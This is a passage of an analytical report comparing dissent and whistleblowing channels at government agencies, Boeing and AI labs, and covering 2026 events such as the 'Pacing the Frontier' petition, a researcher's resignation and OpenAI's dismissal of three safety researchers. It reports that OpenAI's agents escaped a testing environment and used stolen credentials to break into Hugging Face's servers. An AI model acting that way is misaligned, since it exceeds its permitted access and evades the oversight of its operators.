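| Who judges the argument | Officials who answer to the secretary | A panel advises and a manager decides | The company, under FAA oversight |
| Protection | Bans on reprisal and on revealing authors | Ban on reprisal, and confidential filing through a manager | Company policy, whistleblower law and a ban on interfering with engineers who act for the FAA |

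Requiring a written reply makes it harder for leaders to ignore a dissenter and takes little effort. Its value depends on what the reply has to contain. A State Department official can thank a dissenter for a thoughtful message without addressing any of its arguments, whereas an NRC decision-maker has to explain the outcome well enough for an independent reader to follow. The dissenter can then challenge those reasons on appeal. Boeing's engineers could get a stronger response by withholding approval, but a colleague could pressure them instead of answering their objections.

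Independent review of dissent is harder to arrange. The State Department asks the secretary's own staff to handle criticism of the secretary's policy, and the NRC lets the head of an office overrule the panel. Only Boeing's engineers had an outside judge that could enforce its view, and that seems to have been decisive in the 2022 dispute. But outside judges help only if disputes reach them, and during the development of the MAX they often did not. Outside judges also need rules to apply: the FAA can decide whether a calculation meets a standard, but no regulator could have judged whether the State Department's Afghanistan policy was wise.

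When dissent threatened something leaders badly wanted, the formal protections usually stayed in place but protected dissenters less. The State Department's rules still include its dissent channel, but staff have reason to fear that using it will hurt their chances of promotion. The NRC kept its dissent processes but allowed much less time for them. Boeing's engineers could still say no, but some expected to suffer for it. Dissenters with a written right to object may therefore need protection from lower ratings and exclusion from meetings more than from dismissal, since a manager can impose those penalties without formally punishing anyone for dissent.

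The cables and opinions with known outcomes are a selected sample, so nobody can use them to calculate how often dissent succeeds. The State Department holds 404 messages in its retired files, but the ones it has declassified are at least 35 years old, and most of the recent ones that are public were leaked. Diplomats have little reason to leak advice that the department accepts. At Boeing, investigators found the emails and surveys because two aircraft had crashed, and they had no such reason to search for objections that had prevented an accident. Officials who run a channel have the opposite bias, since they can choose to mention the successes.

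Records of formal cases also leave out disagreements settled beforehand. A manager may correct a document partly because an engineer could otherwise refuse to concur, and no case file would record that success. Harrison noted that the NRC can't measure how many disputes end informally. It can count the formal ones because it numbers every accepted DPO, and it posts a summary for staff when each case closes. Filers can also ask the agency to publish the whole file, though those who fear for their careers may be the least likely to ask.

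## Reporting channels at AI labs and the laws behind them

The State Department and the nuclear regulator invite staff to argue that an official decision is wrong. AI labs have mostly built channels for noncompliance reports, which allege that the company has broken its own rules or the law. An employee who rejects the house view may think the company is making a terrible mistake even though everybody followed the rules, and can't use a noncompliance channel to report that.

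### Broken rules and bad judgements

Anthropic's RSP is detailed enough to test the distinction on examples.

| An employee believes that | Is it a breach of the RSP? | Where the objection can go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic published a Risk Report seven months after the last one | Yes, the limit is six months | Noncompliance report |
| Executives relied heavily on a marginal risk argument without approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | Noncompliance report |
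| A Risk Report left out a test result that made a model look dangerous | Probably, because the reports must document relevant results | Noncompliance report |
| A Risk Report gives all the evidence but rates the risk too low | No | Internal feedback on the draft |
| Anthropic should stop training frontier models | No | Conversations with colleagues and managers |

Some of the RSP's duties also apply only once the company has made a particular judgement. For example, an outside review can become mandatory when a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research. If an employee thinks a model has crossed it but the executives sincerely disagree, the employee can't report the missing review as a breach.

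Noncompliance reports can still help a dissenter, because a broken rule is sometimes a sign of a deeper problem. Anthropic's public log of changes to the RSP (Anthropic, 2026) lists shortfalls that the company found in its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. More seriously, some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, which can make a model look safer than it is. Anthropic judged that neither problem had created much risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so the same delay would no longer be a breach.

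### Anthropic's noncompliance policy

Anthropic published its policy on reporting RSP violations in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) called it partial because other kinds of misconduct fall under internal policies the company has not published. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026 and posted the new version in March.

The revision lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation, without the question counting as a report. This should help people who are unsure of the rules or reluctant to accuse a colleague. But the board hears about reports, so a concern settled informally may never reach it.

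Anthropic employees can make a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline. The current RSP gives them a choice of at least two recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. In December 2025, such complaints went to Anthropic's president, who is the chief executive's sister. The company promises to investigate promptly, correct any problem it confirms, keep a record and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

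Who receives a report matters because the Responsible Scaling Officer also approves decisions about models and interprets the RSP. Without another recipient, an employee might have to ask the officer to rule against the officer's own decision.

### What changed when the RSP became less binding

Before February 2026, the RSP committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. If the company had released a model without the safeguards the policy required, an employee could have reported a breach.

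Version 3.0 turned many of those requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following on its own. It also introduced a public roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments". Employees cannot report a missed goal as a breach if Anthropic admits the miss. The rewrite itself was not a breach either, because the RSP lets the board approve changes after consulting the Trust, so employees could not have made a noncompliance report about the new version, however strongly they disagreed with it.

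Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. One could also argue that staff gain little from the right to report a broken promise if the company would have rewritten that promise under pressure anyway. Version 3 also added duties that staff can check. Anthropic must publish Risk Reports, disclose when it has redacted them, and either follow the safety practices it describes or report changes to them. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

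Staff can therefore report more failures of procedure and candour than before, but fewer failures to keep the danger low. The yearly outside review of Anthropic's compliance also covers procedure, not outcomes. Other labs have made similar changes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit and a panel of experts grade AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models neared a danger threshold.

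### OpenAI's two kinds of concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (October 2024) was the first whistleblowing policy published by a major AI company. Under the policy, OpenAI would investigate alleged violations of the law or its employee handbook, but concerns about "business or policy decisions", including strategy, product launches and the company's general direction, went to the teams responsible. For example, an employee who thought OpenAI was releasing models too quickly would have had to take the objection to the people releasing them.

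The January 12 version of OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is 13 pages long, up from three, and adds a category called "AI Safety Concerns". It covers any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. The examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and new risks from more capable models. This is closer to a dissent channel than Anthropic's noncompliance policy is.

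OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns in ordinary work discussions, but they can also go to its Compliance team, openly or through an anonymous system called the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts to check whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information. It can refer the concern to senior leaders, the company's internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. It can also conclude that the appropriate people are already handling the question as a business or policy decision, and leave it with them.

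This review would work well for an engineer who has found a test result the decision-makers haven't seen. It would help much less if the engineer has the same facts as the decision-makers but draws a different conclusion, because Compliance can close the case without judging who is right. At the nuclear regulator, by contrast, a panel has to assess the argument itself. OpenAI states that its review is not a formal investigation, and correctly reminds staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". Compliance officers may also be poorly qualified to settle a technical dispute about AI risk. Still, the policy doesn't guarantee the dissenter written reasons or an appeal.

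OpenAI also aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it promises only to tell the employee when the review is over. The distinction between the two categories is not always clear. Intentional violations of OpenAI's AI safety policies count as misconduct, but the policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP, as an example of a safety concern. An accidental breach could therefore get the less formal review.

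OpenAI bans retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but its definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". The policy needs some exclusion like this, or a poor performer could avoid criticism by filing a report. But Burris's experiments and the nuclear regulator's surveys suggested that a low rating is also a common penalty for dissent, and the manager who gives it may sincerely believe it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that a negative review can count as retaliation, so an employee would need to show why the manager gave it.

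### How the labs compare

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the new policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI found that it at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made on the 2024 version, though OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them. AIWI still wanted an appeals process, more evidence that Compliance is independent of executives, and a clear statement of whether staff could enforce the company's promises in court.

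The Future of Life Institute scored policies out of ten in its November 2025 *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* and again in July 2026.

| | What the company has published | 2025 score | 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its policy on RSP noncompliance | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | Its full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 2.2 | 4.7 |
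| xAI | A short statement | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Google scores about as well as Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's assessment without publishing its policy, because the institute also counts companies' survey answers. Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and bans retaliation, according to the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). xAI has said only that its employees are protected if they report imminent public safety threats to government agencies. Meta keeps its main whistleblower policy internal. By mid-2026, it was developing a procedure for reporting breaches of its AI safety framework and catastrophic dangers, and planned to send all such reports to executives, including its chief AI officer.

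The gaps between the top three companies are too small to mean much. In 2026 the institute gave OpenAI zero, down from ten in 2025, for letting anonymous reporters exchange messages with investigators, although the new policy describes a system for this. Correcting that item alone would raise OpenAI's overall score to 5.6. The individual items are more informative than the overall scores. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports and giving feedback on time, while Anthropic got zero for both. Google was the only company to get any credit for an appeals process.

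### Agreements not to criticize

The labs began publishing these policies after a dispute about what former employees could say. In May 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had been requiring departing staff to sign a promise not to disparage the company in order to keep their vested equity (shares they had already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, even though the equity made up most of his family's wealth.

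Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat of losing it can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. OpenAI dropped the requirement. The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that whistleblowers also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, to investigate. In July 2024, insiders alleged that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators, which the company denied.

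In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from warning the public and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated. The letter asked companies to:

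- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and stop punishing such criticism by withholding money people had earned
- create "a verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, a request that AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes
- let staff criticize the company publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other routes have failed

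These requests cover any concern about risk, not just noncompliance. The last request is the hardest for a company to accept because it lets the employee decide when the other routes have failed.

Anthropic had a similar but smaller problem. In July 2024 it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and publicly renounced them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy now bars it from imposing such terms in a way that could discourage current, former or prospective employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any agreement with a non-disparagement clause must leave the signer free to raise those concerns and to disclose that the clause exists.

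OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only when the company and the employee agree not to disparage each other. Its confidentiality agreements still cover trade secrets, including for former staff, though OpenAI (2026) makes an exception for legally protected disclosures. A former employee may therefore be able to criticize the company as reckless but not publish the test result that prompted the criticism.

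A company can improve its policy while still enforcing an agreement against a critic, as Meta did. Its score from the institute more than doubled between 2025 and 2026. Over the same period, an emergency arbitration ruling barred Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from disparaging the company or promoting her memoir about it, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must keep to it.

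### California's SB 53

The strongest American protection specific to AI is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but perhaps not a salesperson who learns that a customer is misusing one. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined employees more broadly.

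The act protects covered employees from retaliation for telling the authorities about a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Reports of such a danger are protected even if the company has broken no rule. The law defines a catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A researcher with good reason to think that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon could therefore be protected even if the lab had followed its own procedures, but one who thinks that every release speeds up a dangerous race probably would not be, because that danger is too general.

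SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a lab can now break the law by breaking some of its own promises. But Anthropic handles these requirements in a separate compliance framework, so a breach of the RSP is not automatically a breach of SB 53.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. The company has to update the reporter every month on its investigation and response, and report to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's January 2026 policy did not mention the monthly updates, the quarterly reports or the act's requirement that companies notify staff of their rights every year. OpenAI may do all three anyway, but an employee could not learn that from the policy. OpenAI does let all staff use its anonymous line, not only those the law covers. The Future of Life Institute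 lists similar provisions on retaliation and internal channels in an Illinois measure, SB 315.

### Federal and European law

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI, and its general whistleblower protections have gaps. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the SEC, so an employee who tells only a manager isn't covered. An older law, Sarbanes-Oxley, does protect internal reports of suspected shareholder fraud at listed companies. Anthropic's staff gained that protection when its shares were listed in November 2026. It could cover an engineer who reports that the company has knowingly misled investors about a model's safety, but it would not cover one who thinks an honest risk estimate is too low.

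Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with some support from both parties. The bill would protect people who report lawbreaking or a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. It had not passed by January 2026 and will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that a federal law's definition of risk would be crucial. A law built around public health, for example, might not clearly cover a warning about AI systems' powers of persuasion.

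The White House's September 2026 accord with AI companies has so far added little for dissenters. The deadlines the government announced in December, as Reuters reported them, cover internal safety teams, outside auditors and standards for internal controls. None covers staff dissent, though the control standards due in January 2027 could include reporting channels.

The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive protects a wide range of people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and those who help a whistleblower. Since August 2026 it has explicitly covered reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, the EU body that oversees the most capable models, opened a secure tool for such reports in November 2025. The directive can protect someone who goes to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the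 public faces imminent danger. Like a noncompliance policy, it mainly protects people who report breaches, so it offers little to a researcher who thinks that a lab obeys the AI Act but should not exist.

### Leaks and manageable companies

Executives have reasonable objections to stronger whistleblower protections. According to Transformer, they fear these could make companies unmanageable or give staff an excuse to release trade secrets. An AI lab has secrets that outsiders could misuse, such as ways around a model's safeguards. It also employs many people with strong and conflicting views about risk. If everyone who lost an argument could publish the evidence, executives would probably share less of it with staff, and internal debate would suffer.

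These objections apply most strongly to protecting public disclosure, which SB 53 does not do. It protects reports to people inside the company who can act on them and to government authorities, who can keep a trade secret. Even so, The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections because of the risk to trade secrets. Anthropic did support SB 53. One AI company, which AIWI declined to name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over AIWI's campaign for labs to publish their policies. A policy describes procedures, so publishing it seems unlikely to reveal a trade secret.

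James Ball, who wrote the Transformer article and has worked with many whistleblowers, says they usually go to the media only after trying official channels without success. Reporters don't meet the people whose companies listened to them, so his experience is poor evidence of how often channels fail. It does suggest that a working channel could prevent some leaks.

### Evidence of use

No lab regularly publishes figures on how many reports it receives, what they concern or what happens to the people who make them. The Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its 2026 index zero for measuring whether their reporting systems work. Anthropic has promised to monitor compliance with its policy and, according to AIWI, has informally shared some information about the policy's use through a review with METR. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 percent published whistleblowing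 statistics, so confidentiality does not rule out publishing such figures.

A 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The study does not prove that the reports prevented the fines and lawsuits, but a lab with no reports should not assume that it has no problems.

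The evidence on what happens to people who report concerns is mostly discouraging. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that about 75 percent of whistleblower award recipients had first raised the problem internally, compared with 95 percent of people in documented retaliation cases. The odds of having reported internally were therefore about six times higher in the retaliation group, but the two groups probably differ in other ways, and a company can hardly retaliate against someone it doesn't know has complained. Still, AIWI has reason to advise employees with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before using an internal channel.

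AIWI also interviewed current and former staff and contractors at frontier AI companies. Many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One said that even asking about the procedures felt uncomfortable. Another thought that using official channels was more likely to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" than to dismissal. AIWI does not report how many people it interviewed, and the interviews probably have the same selection problem as its survey. A lab could get better evidence by surveying its own staff anonymously. The Future of Life Institute suggests a benchmark of at least 70 percent of staff agreeing that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but no lab appears to have published such a result.

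## Open dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Most of the publicly visible dissent at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 bypassed official reporting channels. In July, employees of several labs petitioned the US government to prepare ways of slowing AI development. In September, a researcher left Anthropic and publicly accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, and some colleagues still at Anthropic backed much of the warning. Around October 1, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, who then disputed its reasons in an open letter.

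The background to these events was a security incident that OpenAI revealed in July. A swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents were looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate.

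### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

The petition appeared on July 28. Its signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz reproduced the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* and stressed that it was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one.

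News reports have put the number of signatories at between just over 1,000 and just over 1,300, mainly because people kept signing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on July 28, has 1,134 names and anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total was 1,224 the next day, and Willison reported 1,324 by August 2. The researchers whom OpenAI later fired counted 394 signatories from the company, which is consistent with the list still growing.

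These were small minorities of each company's staff. Mowshowitz quotes a tally that divided the early counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn, which gave 9.8 percent for Anthropic, 3.3 percent for OpenAI and 1.9 percent for Google and its DeepMind lab. The headcounts are rough, and many people had probably not seen the petition by then, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many employees disagreed with it.

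Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four other co-founders signed the petition, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Both companies endorsed it. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The petition is hard to count as internal dissent, because an Anthropic employee who signed it was agreeing with the chief executive. It is also based on a central premise of the frontier argument, that a lab can't safely slow down while its rivals continue. Signers asked governments to change that situation and did not have to say that their own employer should stop.

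Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, criticized the petition for "softpedaling". He objected particularly to the words "to realize AI's potential", which imply that the technology will turn out well if people handle it with a little more care. Mowshowitz thought the criticism was too harsh, because more explicit language would have attracted fewer signatures. The vague wording allowed people with very different views to sign. In their public comments, one OpenAI researcher described a "deadly race", another thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, and a third opposed stopping.

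The petition may still have helped dissenters. Janis thought members of a group take each other's silence for consent, and a public list of signers makes that mistake less likely. A researcher who had wondered whether anyone else wanted the option of slowing down could now find the names of hundreds of colleagues who did.

Although their chief executives or chief scientists had signed the petition, 267 of the 1,134 early signatories, or 24 percent, left their names off. Some may have worried about future employers or online abuse, and others may have doubted that their company's support would last. The number alone doesn't establish their reasons, but it suggests that leaders' approval does not make everyone comfortable speaking openly.

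### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, had signed the petition under his own name, and six weeks later he resigned. Most reports, including Hajdari's *A gamble with our lives* (2026), date his resignation to Tuesday, September 8, though Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026) gives the Monday.

Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed the stakes for civilization. Anthropic's staff, in his view, understood the risks but were racing to be first because they believed no rival would be as responsible. That belief is the core of Anthropic's house view, and Coxon rejected the strategy based on it.

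He also gave up money to do so. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, which puts the date in early November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. He pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. The sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but people also give up money for mistaken beliefs, so it isn't evidence that he was right.

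Several current Anthropic employees responded to Coxon in public. Evan Hubinger, who had set up the stress-testing team, wrote that Coxon was right that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill all humans, and put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that employees tend to be more worried the more senior they are. He thought companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

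These endorsements supported some of Coxon's claims more clearly than others. The claim that AI could kill everyone was already close to the house view. Hubinger's statement about the missing plan was more of a challenge to Anthropic's case for being at the frontier. The colleagues were less clear about whether they thought the company was behaving irresponsibly, as Coxon had charged. Benton's phrase could be read as agreeing, but Hubinger and Marks mainly confirmed what people at the labs believe and why they carry on, which someone can accept while still thinking Anthropic should stay at the frontier.

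Hubinger's estimate also doesn't contradict the "low" risk in Anthropic's August Risk Report. The report assessed the models Anthropic had then, while Hubinger was estimating the danger from everything anyone might build over ten years. Nolan compares Hubinger's estimate with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, in which the typical respondent gave a 10 percent chance that losing control of advanced AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. But the survey question had no time limit, so Hubinger's estimate is more alarming.

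It is unclear whether Anthropic directly answered the charge of irresponsibility. Amodei published an essay about pacing the frontier that month, and Hubinger quoted it on X, adding that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". By then the company's leaders and its internal critics were using much the same language, although Coxon wanted people to reconsider doing the work at all. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work.

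No public report appears to describe any penalty for Hubinger, Marks or Benton, and a news article in late November still called Hubinger Anthropic's alignment lead. This is a good sign, but outsiders would not see penalties such as lower ratings and exclusion from meetings, which nuclear regulators and Boeing's engineers complained about. The evidence is also limited because all three were established safety researchers whose departure would have embarrassed Anthropic two months before it went public.

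Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by the day after he resigned, compared with about 1 million in two days for a post by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic with a similar warning in February. Lichtenberg doubts that the argument explains the difference. By September most Americans opposed rapid data centre construction, which gave Coxon's post a receptive audience, and people may have shared it partly because everyone else was. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days, while a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", as The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports. Researchers deciding whether to resign in protest can't control these conditions, and Sharma's post might have had the same reception if he had waited seven months.

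### The dismissals at OpenAI

The *Wall Street Journal* reported on October 1 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures and broken the trust that its work depends on. On October 8 the three published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* denied that they had acted outside their jobs and said that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was making former colleagues afraid to speak.

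OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings were "not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. The researchers have been more specific in the letter and in their own posts.

| | Work at OpenAI | Reason for the dismissal, by the researcher's account | The researcher's defence |
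|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | How he communicated with METR, a reason OpenAI gave him only orally | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still developing its rules for such an investigation |
| Wang | Programme manager who helped lead work on safety cases | Access to an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, had asked IT to remove the access, and reported within minutes that she had opened a sensitive email by accident |
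| Balesni | Research on misaligned models, and talks with other companies about keeping models easy to monitor | His own interpretation is that all three put safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material |

The researchers themselves say that Korbak communicated closely with METR, Balesni shared edited material with people outside the company, and Wang opened an email she should not have seen, so these facts seem undisputed. The disagreement is over whether any of this broke the rules at the time, and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three. Unlike Korbak, it did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face incident.

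The researchers also denied rumours that they were the source of a September 1 article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make models harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard of an allegation about a shared board-level memo, but wrote that OpenAI had never raised it with them.

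OpenAI may have fired the three for breaches it would have punished in anyone, treated real breaches more severely because of who was involved, or used minor ones as a pretext. To tell which happened, an outsider would need the written rules, the investigation's findings, and some idea of how OpenAI treats other employees who do the same things. None of that is public, so the public evidence does not show whether dissent played a part. Neither side appears to have added anything decisive since mid-October.

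Earlier disputes at OpenAI don't settle it either. In 2024 the company fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Izmailov had spent time on the safety team. OpenAI also dismissed a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, which became public in February 2026. KFGO, relaying the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". Reporters are much more interested in fired safety researchers than in other fired employees, so the well-known cases would suggest a pattern even if OpenAI treated everyone alike.

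It is also unclear whether the three were dissenters. Their letter asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, and to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor. On the second point they quoted Pachocki, who had said much the same in public. They were holding the company to positions its leaders had already taken. That can still be unwelcome, particularly when a position becomes hard to keep, but it is milder disagreement than Coxon's.

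If OpenAI employees believe that conduct which was normal in September led to dismissal in October, they will be more careful, whatever the company intended. Wang wrote that the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. She and her co-authors are interested parties, and they do not say how many colleagues were frightened. Still, their request that OpenAI set out clearly how staff may work with outside organizations is reasonable. The company may have good legal and privacy reasons not to discuss three people's conduct in public, but those reasons would not prevent it from explaining the rules.

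Hubinger and his colleagues published opinions, whereas OpenAI's allegations concerned information. OpenAI's researchers also criticize the company's strategy online with few apparent consequences, so these events don't show that Anthropic tolerates dissent and OpenAI doesn't. Distinguishing between opinions and information is reasonable for a lab with secrets to protect, but it limits what a dissenter can do. An employee can say that AI is dangerous without revealing a secret, but usually needs a test result or a memo to show that a particular model is dangerous or that a particular decision was wrong. Disclosing such evidence carries the greatest risk of dismissal.

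### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Managers have more reason to listen to someone who could credibly leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most will go first, and the organization will lose its best critics. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to argue.

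Top AI researchers are in an unusually strong position because companies badly need them and rivals would hire them at once. Curi reports that an OpenAI investor thought AI chief executives had to prioritize safety and accept regulation in order to keep their best people. She describes several effects of this bargaining power:

- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a further donation of $25 million to a political group that promotes AI. Some researchers had criticized the group in public.
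- Researchers and other employees say they helped to move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.
- Researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

The donation is the most persuasive example, since researchers had criticized the group and Brockman then did roughly what they wanted. The change of position on state bills is harder to interpret. OpenAI attributes its policies to what it sees in its own technology and how quickly that is advancing, but people close to the companies told Curi that executives had come to think some regulation was inevitable and wanted to influence it. The Hugging Face break-in, public hostility to AI and pressure from researchers all gave OpenAI reason to change its position within the same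 few months. It might well have supported the two bills even if its staff had said nothing.

OpenAI's explanation also overlaps with the researchers'. Executives learn what the technology can do largely from researchers, who choose which results to show them and how urgently to present them. A researcher who persuades the chief executive that models are advancing dangerously fast has influenced policy, even if the chief executive sincerely attributes the policy change to the models' progress.

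A better test of bargaining power would be a decision that required the company to give up something important. Brockman's donation did not affect when OpenAI released a model, and supporting a state bill puts a company at little disadvantage if competitors have to obey it too. Nolan reports that both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done, partly because of growing concern among staff. But on August 28, a month after the petition, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, then its most capable release. Researchers may have found it easier to influence political decisions than decisions about what to build.

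An employee's bargaining power also depends on where they would go if they quit. A researcher who thinks OpenAI is too careless can threaten to join Anthropic, in which case OpenAI would lose an employee and strengthen a rival. Coxon thought neither company was acting responsibly and, according to Hajdari, left the industry. A company loses less when an employee does that than when they join a rival. So the people who disagree most deeply with the house view, those who object to building frontier AI at all, have less bargaining power than colleagues who only want it built more carefully.

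Their departures also reduce the dissent that leaders hear afterwards. Suppose that 30 of a lab's 100 researchers think it should stop training frontier models, and 10 of those 30 resign. Support for stopping in an internal poll would then fall from 30 percent to 22 percent (20 of 90). The leaders might conclude that they had reassured people, although nobody had changed their mind.

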